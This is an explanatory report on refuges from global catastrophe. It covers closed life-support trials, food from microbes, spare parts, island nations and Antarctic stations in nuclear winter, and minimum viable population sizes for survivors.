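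Growing crops in sunlight would save the electricity, but a greenhouse roof exposes the refuge to whatever has happened on the surface. Greenhouses also take much more space. Biosphere 2 used 250 square metres of farmland per person and still did not produce a full diet, and its crops would have done far worse in a nuclear winter.

### Food from chemistry and microbes

Baum and colleagues argue that a surface-independent refuge could become much more self-sufficient by making food chemically. Stored food could fill much of the refuge's space. Crops would help clean the air but use more energy. They concede that synthetic food might be less pleasant to eat.

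A chemical plant would take hydrogen from water and carbon from carbon dioxide, then use catalysts, heat and pressure to build fats or simple sugars. This avoids the large energy losses of growing crops under lamps, which occur in both the lamps and the leaves. But the reactions tend to produce mixtures, so the plant would have to remove whatever people cannot digest. Proteins and vitamins would be harder to make without living cells because their structures are more complicated than those of fats.

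Some bacteria can already make protein from the same ingredients. They get energy by combining hydrogen with oxygen and use it to build new cells from carbon dioxide and ammonia. García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues (2021), in *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation*, consider such bacteria as a way to feed people when a nuclear winter, a supervolcano or an asteroid impact has ruined harvests. A sealed refuge could use them too. In simplified form, the two steps are

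$$\mathrm{2H_2O \rightarrow 2H_2 + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{CO_2 + 2H_2 \rightarrow CH_2O + H_2O}$$

Together they amount to the same reaction as photosynthesis, so this way of making food also renews the oxygen.

Feeding one person on bacteria could take about 0.6 kilowatts, a tenth or less of what lamps need. This estimate assumes, in round numbers, that splitting water captures 70 per cent of the electricity as hydrogen and that the bacteria store 30 per cent of the hydrogen's energy in their cells, for an overall efficiency of 21 per cent. Stirring, cooling and drying the bacteria would add to the total.

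But people cannot live on bacteria or algae alone. Gitelson and Lisovsky estimate that 300 to 400 grams of algae contain enough of every essential amino acid, the parts of protein that the body cannot make. That amount also contains 15 to 20 grams of nucleic acids, which the body breaks down into uric acid, a cause of gout and kidney stones. They think single-celled algae could provide only 5 to 10 per cent of the food, and they expect similar products from bacteria that feed on hydrogen. Processing could remove some of the nucleic acids but would need more equipment.

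A mixed diet looks more promising. If crops under lamps supplied a tenth of the calories, and bacteria and synthetic fats and sugars supplied the rest at 20 per cent efficiency, each person would need roughly 1.1 to 1.7 kilowatts. The crops would add vitamins and some variety. But none of the long trials tested such a diet, so a refuge would save power by relying on food with a much shorter track record than wheat.

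### Spare parts and the industries behind them

The closure figures from the trials leave out machinery. Those for BIOS-3 include soap, salt and water filters, but not lamps or pumps. Its builders hung the lamps through holes in the ceiling so that workers could change them from outside. The occupants of a sealed refuge would have to store or make every replacement themselves.

Gitelson and Lisovsky write that every system failure they saw in many years of experiments came from the equipment rather than the organisms. They attribute this to the ability of living things to repair and copy themselves. An algal tank holds about ten trillion cells, any one of which could regrow the whole population, while a broken pump needs somebody to repair it. They conclude that machinery will limit how long closed life support can last. Biosphere 2 is a reason for some caution, since its soil caused the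 oxygen loss there while the machines were working. But better design could have prevented that loss, whereas pumps wear out however well they are designed.

The International Space Station shows how heavily recycling depends on deliveries. In 2024 a pump in its urine processor failed, and NASA sent up a replacement on the next crewed flight, leaving behind some of the astronauts' clothes to make room.

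Suppose a refuge has 50 pumps and each fails once every five years on average. Its occupants can expect 10 failures a year, or 100 in a decade. If the failures come at random, a cautious planner would store about 125 spare pumps to cover an unlucky decade, or about 1,080 to cover a century. LED lamps that last 50,000 hours would burn out in under six years of constant use. Spares also age in storage, as rubber seals harden and some electronic parts dry out.

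Occupants could store fewer spare parts if they repaired broken machines, but they would still need bearings, wire, seals and tools. A metal 3-D printer with enough metal powder could make a bracket or a pump casing, but not a computer chip. Chip factories need extremely pure silicon, special gases and machines that only a few companies can build, and those companies depend on thousands of suppliers. Medicines also have long supply chains, and many lose their strength within years. These dependencies support Hanson's doubt that a hundred people could keep modern machines working for long.

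The occupants could hold out longer with simpler equipment, such as hand-turned fans and pumps with parts that a small workshop could make. But such equipment can't split water to make oxygen or light a field of wheat. The more completely a refuge closes itself off from the surface, the more it needs the machines that its occupants are least able to replace. Biosphere 2 did not settle whether a closed system can handle everything from pest control to the production of medicines and building materials. Dempster says that space colonists would first need convincing tests of all these, and that some of the tests would have to run for decades.

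### Closure in designs and in practice

Planned habitats would be much more self-sufficient than any that crews have lived in. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a simulated system with 99.4 per cent closure and a planned greenhouse of 528 square metres that would supply all the food for 18 astronauts. Lunar Palace 1 had 30 square metres per person and still needed food from outside. The planned greenhouse would have 29, so it would have to produce considerably more food per square metre.

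Few groups can test such designs. NASA ran shorter trials in the 1990s, including one in which wheat renewed a single person's air for 15 days, as *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization* recounts. NASA also planned a larger complex, BIO-Plex, but cancelled and demolished it after 2004. Porterfield and colleagues found that no official programme outside China was still pursuing a complete closed system for a crew.

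Recent work has mostly been preparation. *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS‑3 Closed Ecosystem* (Saltykov, Barkhatov and colleagues, 2025) checks a new computer model against the old Siberian results. *A greener future for Earth through space exploration research* (Matt, 2026) reports that more than 40 scientists have listed the breakthroughs in plant science and technology still needed for long stays on the Moon and Mars. Beihang University says its team is preparing experiments for a space station and the Moon.

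The longest convincing demonstration of a sealed facility maintaining its own air and water lasted 370 days, with two changes of crew. The stay in Biosphere 2 lasted two years, but the crew needed oxygen from outside. The closest anyone has come to producing a full diet was in Japan, where two people lived for 28 days in a facility that regrew more than 90 per cent of their food. Nobody has shown that a sealed facility can make all its own replacement machinery and parts for any length of time.

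On this evidence, the best plan for a ten-year refuge would be to recycle the air and water and store the food. Growing food becomes worthwhile when a stay lasts so many decades that the stores would be impractically large. Over a stay that long, the occupants would also have to replace most of the equipment used to grow it.

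## Which islands and polar stations could carry on alone?

People on an island breathe open air, drink rainwater and grow crops in sunlight, so they need none of the machinery that wears out in a sealed refuge, but they are exposed to any change in the weather. A few island nations could probably feed their people through a severe nuclear winter, but none of them makes all the fuel, medicines and spare parts its people now use. Antarctic stations depend much more on outside supplies, since ships and aircraft also bring almost all their food.

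### The island nations with the best prospects

Much of the research on island refuges comes from two New Zealanders, Matt Boyd of the consultancy Adapt Research and Nick Wilson of the University of Otago. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), they used published data on location, population, resources and society to compare 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The others, including rich countries such as Japan and Malta, were well behind. Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

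An island's main advantage in a pandemic is that its government can keep infected people out. According to Turchin and Green, quarantine prevented any influenza deaths in New Caledonia and American Samoa in 1918. Australia and New Zealand also had relatively few deaths from COVID-19, but cargo ships kept arriving, so the pandemic did not show whether either country could manage without trade. They would have to if a pandemic killed a large share of the world's dockers, sailors and refinery workers.

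Boyd and Wilson then looked at nuclear winters and other catastrophes that block sunlight. They started with 38 island nations and eliminated those that could not feed themselves. For each nation, they took the food energy it produces per person, $P$, and reduced it by the fraction $r$ that a crop model predicts it would lose after a nuclear war. A nation passed if

$$P(1-r) \geq 2{,}200\ \text{kcal per person per day}$$

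which is roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. For example, a country that produces 5,000 kilocalories per person and loses 60 per cent would be left with 2,000, and would fail. In the most severe scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu passed. (Some researchers think even an all-out war would produce much less soot.)

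Boyd and Wilson also compared the islands on 13 factors that might help a society keep its institutions and technology, including energy supply, infrastructure, education and political stability. Australia ranked highest overall. This ranking is weaker evidence than the food test, because several of the indicators measure how a country performs while it can trade. Internet use, for instance, is a poor guide to whether the network would work after imports of electronics stopped. The food test is also limited, because it assumes that people share food equally and treats each nation as a unit, although single islands in Indonesia or the Philippines might do better than the country as a whole.

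The ranking also favours places that could preserve an industrial society, which is more than humanity needs to survive. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have little industry, but *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people there could keep up traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe. Someone who shares Hanson's view that subsistence farmers are the best survivors might rank Vanuatu above Iceland.

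Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics and large infrastructure failures. They found no place that could withstand all of these. Australia did well against the widest range of threats, though its alliance with the United States might draw it into a nuclear war. They suggest that Tasmania, a farming island with a temperate climate, could be a refuge within Australia. Their conclusions fit those of Boyd and Wilson, but Boyd co-wrote the review, and its comparison of countries is partly based on how often the literature mentions each one. Jehn and colleagues describe the results as illustrative rather than a definitive ranking.

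### Why a food surplus is not self-sufficiency

New Zealand exports most of the food it produces, and its harvests would probably fall much less in a nuclear winter than those of Europe or North America. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that he saw little reason why the country would not survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree, citing a 1980s New Zealand study that found that a nuclear war elsewhere would fundamentally disrupt the country even if no bombs fell on it and its climate did not change.

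Farms depend on imports. A dairy farmer needs diesel for the tractor, a tanker to collect the milk, electricity and rubber parts for the milking machine, and a factory to dry or chill the surplus milk. Wilson and Ragnarsson (2026) note in *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions* that New Zealand imports all of its diesel, and that its farmers also use imported seeds, fertiliser, chemicals and machinery. The country's only oil refinery closed in 2022. According to Adapt Research, New Zealanders burn more than 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and have only 21 days' supply onshore at any time.

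Growing a basic diet would take surprisingly little of that fuel. Suppose everyone lived on wheat, which has about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram. At 2,200 kilocalories a day, each person would need 236 kg a year. If a hectare yields 8 tonnes and takes 100 litres of diesel to plough, sow, spray and harvest, the national requirement is

$$\frac{5.3\ \text{million} \times 236\ \text{kg}}{8{,}000\ \text{kg per hectare}} \times 100\ \text{litres per hectare} \approx 16\ \text{million litres}$$

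This is less than half a per cent of current use, and a 21-day supply at ordinary rates of use is about thirteen times as much. Even if cold weather halved the yield, farmers could bring in several harvests before the stock ran out or went stale. They could also grow canola for biodiesel. At about 1,000 litres per hectare, 16,000 hectares would supply the wheat farms, and Wilson and Ragnarsson mention a canola oil plant that might be converted to make the fuel.

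But the calculation leaves out the diesel that lorries, mills, hospitals and other users would need. It also assumes that somebody stops ordinary drivers from using up the diesel in the first three weeks, and that farmers have enough seed to plant several times as much wheat as they do now. *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (Boyd et al., 2024) therefore argues that a country without its own fuel must give priority to producing and distributing food.

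The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted world oil supplies and partly tested New Zealand's ability to carry on alone. In *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026), Boyd and Wilson write that the government still had no agreed plan for rationing fuel or for which critical users should get it first. Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story* quotes Boyd as saying that the foreign ministry had modelled exactly this scenario in July 2025. The closure was a much milder shock than the end of trade, since the rest of the world economy was still working. If officials had no rationing plan for a disruption they had already modelled, they would probably lose valuable fuel in the first weeks of a worse one.

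Medicines would be harder to replace than diesel. *Capacity to manufacture key pharmaceuticals in New Zealand after a global catastrophe* (Wilson, Wood and Boyd, 2025) traces the ingredients of the ten most widely prescribed drugs in New Zealand that can be used for acute treatment. The country could make none of them, mainly because it does not refine petrochemicals. For seven of the ten, it also lacks the catalysts or other special ingredients. The ten include prednisone, which doctors use to treat severe asthma attacks and other inflammation. Many people would die without these drugs, but the population would survive, as populations did before about 1900.

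Boyd and Wilson worry about how such shortages would interact. A power station might shut down for lack of a part that nobody in the country can make, and the loss of power could stop the workshops that repair tractors. They think New Zealand could end up with something like eighteenth-century farming, without digital technology or industry. The population would not die out, but the collapse would delay any recovery elsewhere.

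New Zealand's prospects depend heavily on whether ships could still cross the Tasman Sea. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a 2023 study of what New Zealanders could grow in a nuclear winter, assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia. This is a sensible worst case. Australia has coal, gas, metals and a drug industry that makes some vaccines and generic medicines. Wilson and Ragnarsson think it might supply New Zealand after a catastrophe, but it is a large net importer of oil products. The two countries would be much safer if they agreed beforehand on what each would make for the other. For New Zealand alone, Adapt Research has proposed farming close to cities, choosing crops suited to a catastrophe and producing biofuel as insurance.

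### What happened to islands after Tambora

In April 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora produced the largest eruption in recorded history. Its haze cooled much of the world, and 1816 became known in Europe as the year without a summer. Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, asked whether islands had suffered less than continents. They chose 31 islands covering at least 25,000 square kilometres and with at least 100,000 people today, and searched the historical literature for signs of bad weather, poor harvests and hunger. They also used a reconstruction of past temperatures that combines a climate model with tree rings, corals, early thermometer readings and written records.

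The sea did reduce the cooling. Between 1815 and 1818, the islands averaged 0.29°C colder than in a calmer period, 1779 to 1808, while places at the same latitude 1,000 km inland on the nearest continent averaged 0.48°C colder. Places only 100 km inland cooled by 0.36°C, but the difference between them and the islands could be due to chance. In 1816, islands in the Southern Hemisphere cooled by an average of 0.23°C, less than half as much as those in the north.

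| Island | Cooling in 1816 | Evidence of poor harvests | Evidence of hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1.33°C | Yes | Yes |
| Great Britain | 1.12°C | Yes | Yes |
| Honshū, Japan | 0.91°C | None | None |
| Australia (Sydney) | 0.53°C | Yes, in New South Wales | No data |
| New Zealand, South Island | 0.32°C | No data | No data |
| New Zealand, North Island | 0.30°C | No data | No data |
| Tasmania | 0.28°C | Yes | No data |
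| Java | 0.12°C | None | None |

These results support Boyd and Wilson's preference for Australia and New Zealand, but they are worrying for Iceland, which ranks third in the pandemic studies. Iceland cooled the most of the 31 islands and was one of the four where people definitely went hungry. Icelanders now have geothermal heat and greenhouses, but they also depend heavily on fishing, and Jehn and colleagues expect catches to fall in most seas if sunlight declines.

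Hunger did not depend on temperature alone. Honshū cooled almost as much as Great Britain with no sign of a poor harvest, while Tasmania had poor crops after cooling by less than a third of a degree. Rain, storage, prices and domestic trade also matter, and historians have studied some places much more closely than others. Wilson and colleagues found evidence about harvests for only 12 of the 31 islands. The temperature reconstruction also lacked local evidence for nearly half the islands and relied on the model there.

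The eruption is better evidence of where cooling would be mildest than of whether crops would survive. A severe nuclear winter could cool farmland by many degrees, so an island that cooled half as much as a continent might still lose its harvest. The study's size limit also excluded the individual islands of Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, two of the five nations that passed the food test.

### Communities that lost their suppliers

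The Polynesian settlement of Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, is a longer test of isolation. The island is raised coral limestone, with no good stone for tools. The archaeologist Marshall Weisler found that its settlers had imported basalt from Pitcairn, their nearest neighbour, and pearl shell from Mangareva, several hundred kilometres to the west. The imports stopped by around 1500. The islanders then made adzes from giant clam shells and fish-hooks from poorer local shell, and may have survived for about another century. A Spanish expedition found nobody on Henderson in 1606, and the mutineers from HMS *Bounty* found Pitcairn empty in 1790. It is unclear whether the last inhabitants died there or sailed away.

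Pitcairn has better soil and stone than Henderson, so a lack of tools cannot fully explain why both islands ended up empty. Both had small populations, and canoes from Mangareva had probably brought marriage partners as well as shell. Europeans later found traces of earlier settlers on more than a dozen other empty Polynesian islands. Turchin and Green include Pitcairn among 15 promising islands because the mutineers' descendants have lived there for about two centuries. However, the whole community moved to Norfolk Island in 1856, and only some families came back.

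The Norse settlements in Greenland were much larger, with perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people at their peak, and lasted about 450 years. Settlers from Iceland arrived around 985. They farmed, hunted seals and exchanged walrus ivory for iron and other European goods. The smaller of their two settlements was empty by about 1400, and the other probably lasted until the mid-1400s. The last written record describes a wedding in 1408. Researchers still disagree over how much to blame colder and drier weather, rising seas, a weak market for ivory, conflict or emigration. Inuit communities lived through the same centuries in Greenland with kayaks, harpoons and skin clothing that they could make from what they hunted. Turchin and Green similarly conclude that a small group can probably last a long time only with technology like that of the Inuit or Polynesians.

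Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, is about 2,400 km from the nearest inhabited island. People have lived there since 1816, except from 1961 to 1963, after the British authorities evacuated everyone because of a volcanic eruption. The islanders grew potatoes, kept cattle and sheep, fished, and bartered with passing ships. But so many left in the 1850s that fewer than 30 remained, and in 1885 most of the grown men drowned when they rowed out to trade with a ship. The community recovered with the help of newcomers and visiting ships, which a refuge cut off from the world would not have had.

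Easter Island's population seems to have grown steadily until the 1860s. The familiar account, once used as a warning, is that the islanders felled their trees, overused the land and suffered a collapse in the 1600s, before Europeans arrived. In 2024, the geneticist Víctor Moreno-Mayar and his colleagues tested this with DNA from 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A sharp fall in numbers leaves later generations with fewer distinct ancestors, and therefore with longer stretches of identical DNA. The researchers found evidence of a small founding group but no sign of a collapse in the 1600s. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru took away well over a thousand people, and smallpox killed many of those who were left. By 1877, only 110 people lived on the island.

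A few thousand people with stone tools and gardens therefore did well for about six centuries on 164 square kilometres. This is a stronger case for islands than Pitcairn or Greenland, though Turchin and Green's figure of more than a thousand years relies on an older date for first settlement. The islanders were not completely isolated, since about a tenth of their ancestry came from Native Americans whom they or their forebears had met by the early 1400s.

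Distance also protected the people of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, only until others came with better ships and weapons. Turchin and Green call the islands a proven refuge. The Moriori people lived there alone for several centuries and gave up warfare. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns arrived on a European ship and killed or enslaved them. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 to 101 by 1862.

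All of these communities began with tools they could make or repair by hand. A modern island would start with more knowledge, more kinds of crops and far more people, but most of its people have never had to farm without fuel or treat an infection without imported drugs. Age and isolation alone do not make a settlement a good model for New Zealand. The closest present-day models among the five nations are the farming villages of Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands.

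### Kerguelen and the Antarctic stations

For a purpose-built refuge, Turchin and Green want an island thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, with 100 to 1,000 residents, fertile land, a harbour, its own energy and hills high enough for people to escape a tsunami. They prefer an island without an airport, because aircraft can bring disease. Their favourite is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 km from Réunion, and a return trip by ship takes 28 days. The main island has fresh water, mountains, sheltered fjords and a research station with about 45 people.

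They also mention 3,000 sheep on Kerguelen. If the residents slaughtered 30 per cent of the flock each year and got 20 kg of meat from each animal, at 2,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the meat would feed about 50 people. That is enough for the station, but a refuge of 100 or more would also need fish, seabirds and hardy vegetables. The sheep might not be there, because they are an introduced species and France protects the islands as a nature reserve. Kerguelen has no large trees, so survivors would need stored timber or a seaworthy boat to leave.

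Antarctic stations are just as remote but have no farmland. Roughly 1,000 people spend the winter at about 40 stations, a quarter or less of the summer population. McMurdo, the largest, usually has 150 to 250 winter residents, and the American station at the South Pole has around 40. Aircraft normally cannot reach the Pole from February until late October. The crews are used to isolation and include mechanics, doctors and cooks, but almost all are adults on temporary contracts. Unusually, Argentina's Esperanza base has housed families, and a child was born there in 1978.

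Most stations burn diesel for electricity and heat, and melt snow for water with some of the heat. Wind turbines near McMurdo have supplied only a modest share of the power there. The South Pole station draws roughly 600 kilowatts, which takes about 1.3 million litres of fuel a year. In an emergency, the crew could shut down the telescopes and move into one small building. If 40 people managed with 80 kilowatts of heat from simple burners, they would use less than 80,000 litres a year, and a normal year's fuel would last more than a decade. The Soviet station Vostok is a partial precedent. In April 1982, a fire destroyed its power plant and killed one man, and the other 20 survived the winter with improvised stoves and an old generator.

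At polar stations, food would run out first. Stations stock more than they need for one winter, commonly an extra year's supply, in case sea ice blocks the next delivery. With strict rationing, a crew might last two or three years.

Greenhouses would barely extend how long a polar station could last. In 2018 the German Aerospace Center ran a greenhouse called EDEN ISS near Germany's Neumayer III station. In about nine and a half months, 12.5 square metres of shelves yielded 268 kg of vegetables, mainly lettuce, cucumbers and tomatoes. At about 170 kilocalories per kilogram, the whole harvest contained roughly 45,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one of the station's ten people for less than three weeks. Growing potatoes or wheat would help, but lighting enough crops to feed the whole crew would take much more diesel.

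Crews on the coast could hunt. Twenty-two of Ernest Shackleton's men survived on Elephant Island for four and a half months in 1916, eating mostly seals and penguins. A modern crew would have better shelter, but would need rifles or clubs and enough animals nearby through the winter. People at the South Pole or Vostok would have nothing to hunt. An Antarctic station could shelter a small group from a pandemic or the first year after a war, but its crew would eventually need a ship and a warmer place to go.

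### How often an island would make the difference

When they announced their paper on islands, Turchin and Green guessed that islands would allow survival in less than 1 per cent of all possible catastrophes. They gave no calculation, and the figure depends on which catastrophes one counts. Their list includes runaway nanotechnology, artificial black holes and hostile AI, against which islands would offer little or no lasting protection. Adding more such scenarios lowers the percentage without making islands less useful in a pandemic.

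A better estimate would weight each catastrophe by its probability and count only those in which everyone else dies. The second condition lowers the figure again. In most nuclear winters, for example, some people on the continents would probably survive too, so the islands would not decide whether humanity went extinct. Given all this, 1 per cent is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

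Even so, a small chance might be worth paying for. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe severe enough to threaten extinction is 10 per cent this century, and islands would prevent extinction in 1 per cent of those cases. They would then have a one in a thousand chance of saving humanity. Millions of people already live on suitable islands, so governments could improve those odds cheaply by storing seeds, tools and books, and by planning how to ration fuel. The port islands that Turchin and Green want for their refuge submarines would also help, because a crew could survive the first months aboard and then live on the island.

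Islands could help in many more cases if the aim were to rebuild faster. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could keep its technology at about the level of the mid-twentieth century and repopulate the world within several centuries. That looks optimistic given the evidence on fuel and medicines. New Zealand imported oil and much of its machinery in 1950 too, so even that level of technology would require industries it has never had. Australia has a better chance because of its mines, energy and larger population, especially if its ships can still reach New Zealand's farms.

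## How many survivors does a lasting population need?

A hundred healthy people, half of them women, could probably found a lasting population if they had good land and could multiply quickly. A group that had to stay small for centuries would need at least several hundred people, and keeping today's technology would take millions. Published estimates range from about 100 to more than 40,000 people, mostly because researchers had different goals in mind.

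A minimum viable population is the smallest one with a given chance of surviving for a given time. When the ecologist Mark Shaffer defined the term in 1981, he set the standard at a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Flather, Hayward and colleagues note in *Minimum viable populations* (2011) that he considered these figures tentative and arbitrary, and that later researchers have mostly used a 95 per cent chance over 50 to 100 years. A number of survivors is therefore hard to interpret without a stated probability and period, since a hundred people could be fairly safe for one century but unlikely to last ten.

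### How chance and disaster end small groups

Chance differences between families even out in a large population but may not in a small one. If a group has eight children, there is about a one in seven chance that two or fewer are girls. If it has 80, the chance that a quarter or fewer are girls is below one in 100,000.

Family lines also die out by chance. Suppose each woman has on average $m$ daughters who reach adulthood, with the number varying at random from woman to woman. The chance $q$ that one woman's female line eventually ends is the smallest solution of

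$$q = e^{m(q-1)}$$

If $m$ is 1.1, so that the population grows by a tenth each generation, $q$ is about 0.82. The chance that all their lines end is then 14 per cent for ten women and about one in 16,000 for fifty. If $m$ is 1 or less, every line eventually ends, however many women there were at the start. A small group's survival therefore depends heavily on having more children than it needs to replace itself.

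Larger numbers protect a group well against independent accidents like these, but much less against a fire, a failed harvest or an epidemic that strikes everyone at once. In 1885, for example, a single boat accident drowned most of Tristan da Cunha's grown men. Dividing people between several places protects better against such disasters. A refuge with a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone in it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. With five such refuges, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one lasts, provided the disasters are independent.

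But each of the five groups would be smaller, and so more vulnerable to chance events and inbreeding. They could reduce these risks by exchanging people. A common rule of thumb in conservation is that about one newcomer per generation stops separate groups from drifting far apart genetically.

### Inbreeding and lost variation

Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that cause harm only when a child inherits a copy from each parent. Related parents are more likely to carry the same variant, so their children have more genetic diseases and are more likely to die young. Geneticists measure the risk with the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that a child's two copies of a gene come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 6.25 per cent for the children of first cousins and 25 per cent for those of a brother and sister.

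A small population also loses gene variants because, by chance, some people leave no children and others pass on only half of their genes. This loss does little harm at first, but it can leave descendants less able to adapt to a new disease or climate. The share of the original variation that remains after $t$ generations is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation as fast as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the head count, because children and older people are not having babies and some couples have far more children than others. A group of 100 people might have an effective size of 33. After ten generations, or about 250 years, it would keep

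$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{66}\right)^{10} \approx 0.86$$

or 86 per cent of its variation. The missing 14 per cent is also the average inbreeding coefficient by then, slightly worse than for the children of a half-brother and half-sister.

This calculation assumes that the group stays at 100. If it doubled every generation instead, it would keep about 97 per cent of its variation after ten generations, because nearly all the loss would occur in the first few. Fast growth after leaving a refuge therefore greatly reduces the loss of genetic variation.

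An uneven mix of men and women lowers the effective size. If everyone is of childbearing age and has an equal chance of becoming a parent,

$$N_e = \frac{4 N_m N_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

where $N_m$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of men and women. A submarine crew of 126 men and 14 women would have an effective size of about 50, against 140 for an evenly divided crew. Frozen sperm could raise it cheaply. With sperm from 1,000 donors, 50 women could have an effective size of about 190 in the first generation, nearly twice what they would have with 50 men. The refuge would have to keep the sperm in liquid nitrogen until the women needed it.

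### The 50/500 rule

The best-known guideline for effective size is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. An effective size of 50 limits the rise in inbreeding to 1 per cent per generation, and one of 500 is meant to preserve a population's ability to adapt over the long term. Richard Frankham and two colleagues later argued for doubling the numbers to 100 and 1,000, though others still defend the original rule, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*. An effective size of 100 should limit the loss of fitness to 10 per cent over five generations, according to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*.

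These numbers are effective population sizes, which are usually smaller than head counts, so a refuge would need more people than they suggest. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average ratio of effective to actual size of 0.10 to 0.11 across 102 species. The ratio for a well-run refuge should be higher, because its population would fluctuate less than those of most wild animals. One third is a reasonable assumption, but a tenth would be safer for survivors facing repeated famines and epidemics.

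| Purpose | Effective size | People needed if the ratio is one third | People needed if it is one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inbreeding for about five generations | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| The same, with the doubled figure | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Keep the ability to adapt | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| The same, with the doubled figure | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

A population can survive without meeting these targets. Flather and colleagues point out that the targets are meant to preserve genetic diversity and have little direct connection with the risk of extinction. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* notes that hardly any livestock breeds reach an effective size of 1,000, although these breeds have help from farmers, who choose which animals breed and look after the sick ones.

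One example from the wild is a burrowing rodent in Patagonia. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used DNA from old remains in two caves to estimate that its effective number of females fell from about 95,000 to fewer than 300 nearly 2,900 years ago. The species has since persisted for at least 2,000 years with very little genetic diversity. Species that died out after a similar fall are much harder to study, so this case doesn't show how likely survival is.

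### Estimates from other species

Conservation biologists have also estimated minimum viable populations by simulating births, deaths, inbreeding and catastrophes in particular species. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) collected 287 such estimates for 212 species. The estimates used different time spans and levels of risk, so Traill and colleagues adjusted them all to a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, about 1,000 years for humans. The median was 4,169 individuals across all species and 3,876 for mammals.

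In a later review, *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, Traill, Brook and colleagues concluded that populations need thousands of individuals, rather than hundreds, to withstand bad years and catastrophes. They suggested a target of at least 5,000 adults.

Flather and colleagues objected to using any single figure for all species. They found that estimates varied widely even within a species. After the same adjustment, estimates for grizzly bears ranged from 395 to 44,259, and those for mountain gorillas from 630 to 11,919. The statistical model behind the adjustment explained only about 6 per cent of the variation between estimates. Much of the rest presumably came from local conditions such as hunting, habitat and food.

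Flather and colleagues also found that some high estimates came from populations that were already shrinking fast. In another large data set, the median estimate fell from 1,181 to 355 when they counted only fairly stable populations. If something keeps killing animals faster than they are born, a larger starting population only delays extinction. They give the example of the passenger pigeon, which went extinct although it had once numbered in the billions.

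The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Minimum viable population size*, that there is no universal threshold, and said they had never claimed one. Flather and colleagues suspect that most species need several populations totalling thousands. For humans, a few thousand is a sensible target for a population that must stay about the same size for a millennium. That figure is less useful for judging how many people could start a population, because survivors with good land could soon grow beyond a dangerously small number.

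### Models of human crews

Most calculations for humans come from people planning voyages to other stars or settlements on Mars, where nobody new can join. The anthropologist John Moore used the simulation program ETHNOPOP and concluded that a 200-year voyage should start with 150 to 180 people, according to *HERITAGE* (2017). Smith recommended 40,000 in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). Marin and Beluffi arrived at 98 in *Computing the minimal crew* (2018), and Salotti arrived at 110 in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020).

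| Model | People at the start | Time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years | Enough suitable spouses |
| Smith | 40,000 | About 150 years | High genetic diversity after a severe catastrophe |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | No children between close relatives |
| Salotti | 110 | No fixed limit | Enough hours to do all the work |

Moore wanted to start with young, childless couples who would have their children late, so that each generation would be small and evenly spaced. When Marin and Beluffi simulated a much longer voyage under his rules, with an average limit of two children per woman, every crew died out. A crew of 150 lasted about 600 years, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only about twice as long, roughly 1,300 years. Both shrank by roughly a quarter per generation, because some people were infertile or died early and the limit kept others from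 having enough children to make up for them.

Marin and Beluffi therefore let the birth limit change. In their successful simulations, women could have an average of three children each, between the ages of 32 and 40, until the ship held 450 people. Births then stopped until somebody died. The program also assigned new partners instead of keeping people in lifelong couples, which made it easier to avoid pairing relatives. They ran the simulation 100 times for each starting size. No crew that started with fewer than 28 people reached the destination, while about half of the crews of 50 and all of the crews of 98 did.

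This result depends on the crew having room to grow. A catastrophe killed 30 per cent of the crew, but only in year 2500, when any surviving crew was close to its maximum size. An early epidemic would have been far more dangerous. Even with a hundred successes out of a hundred, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

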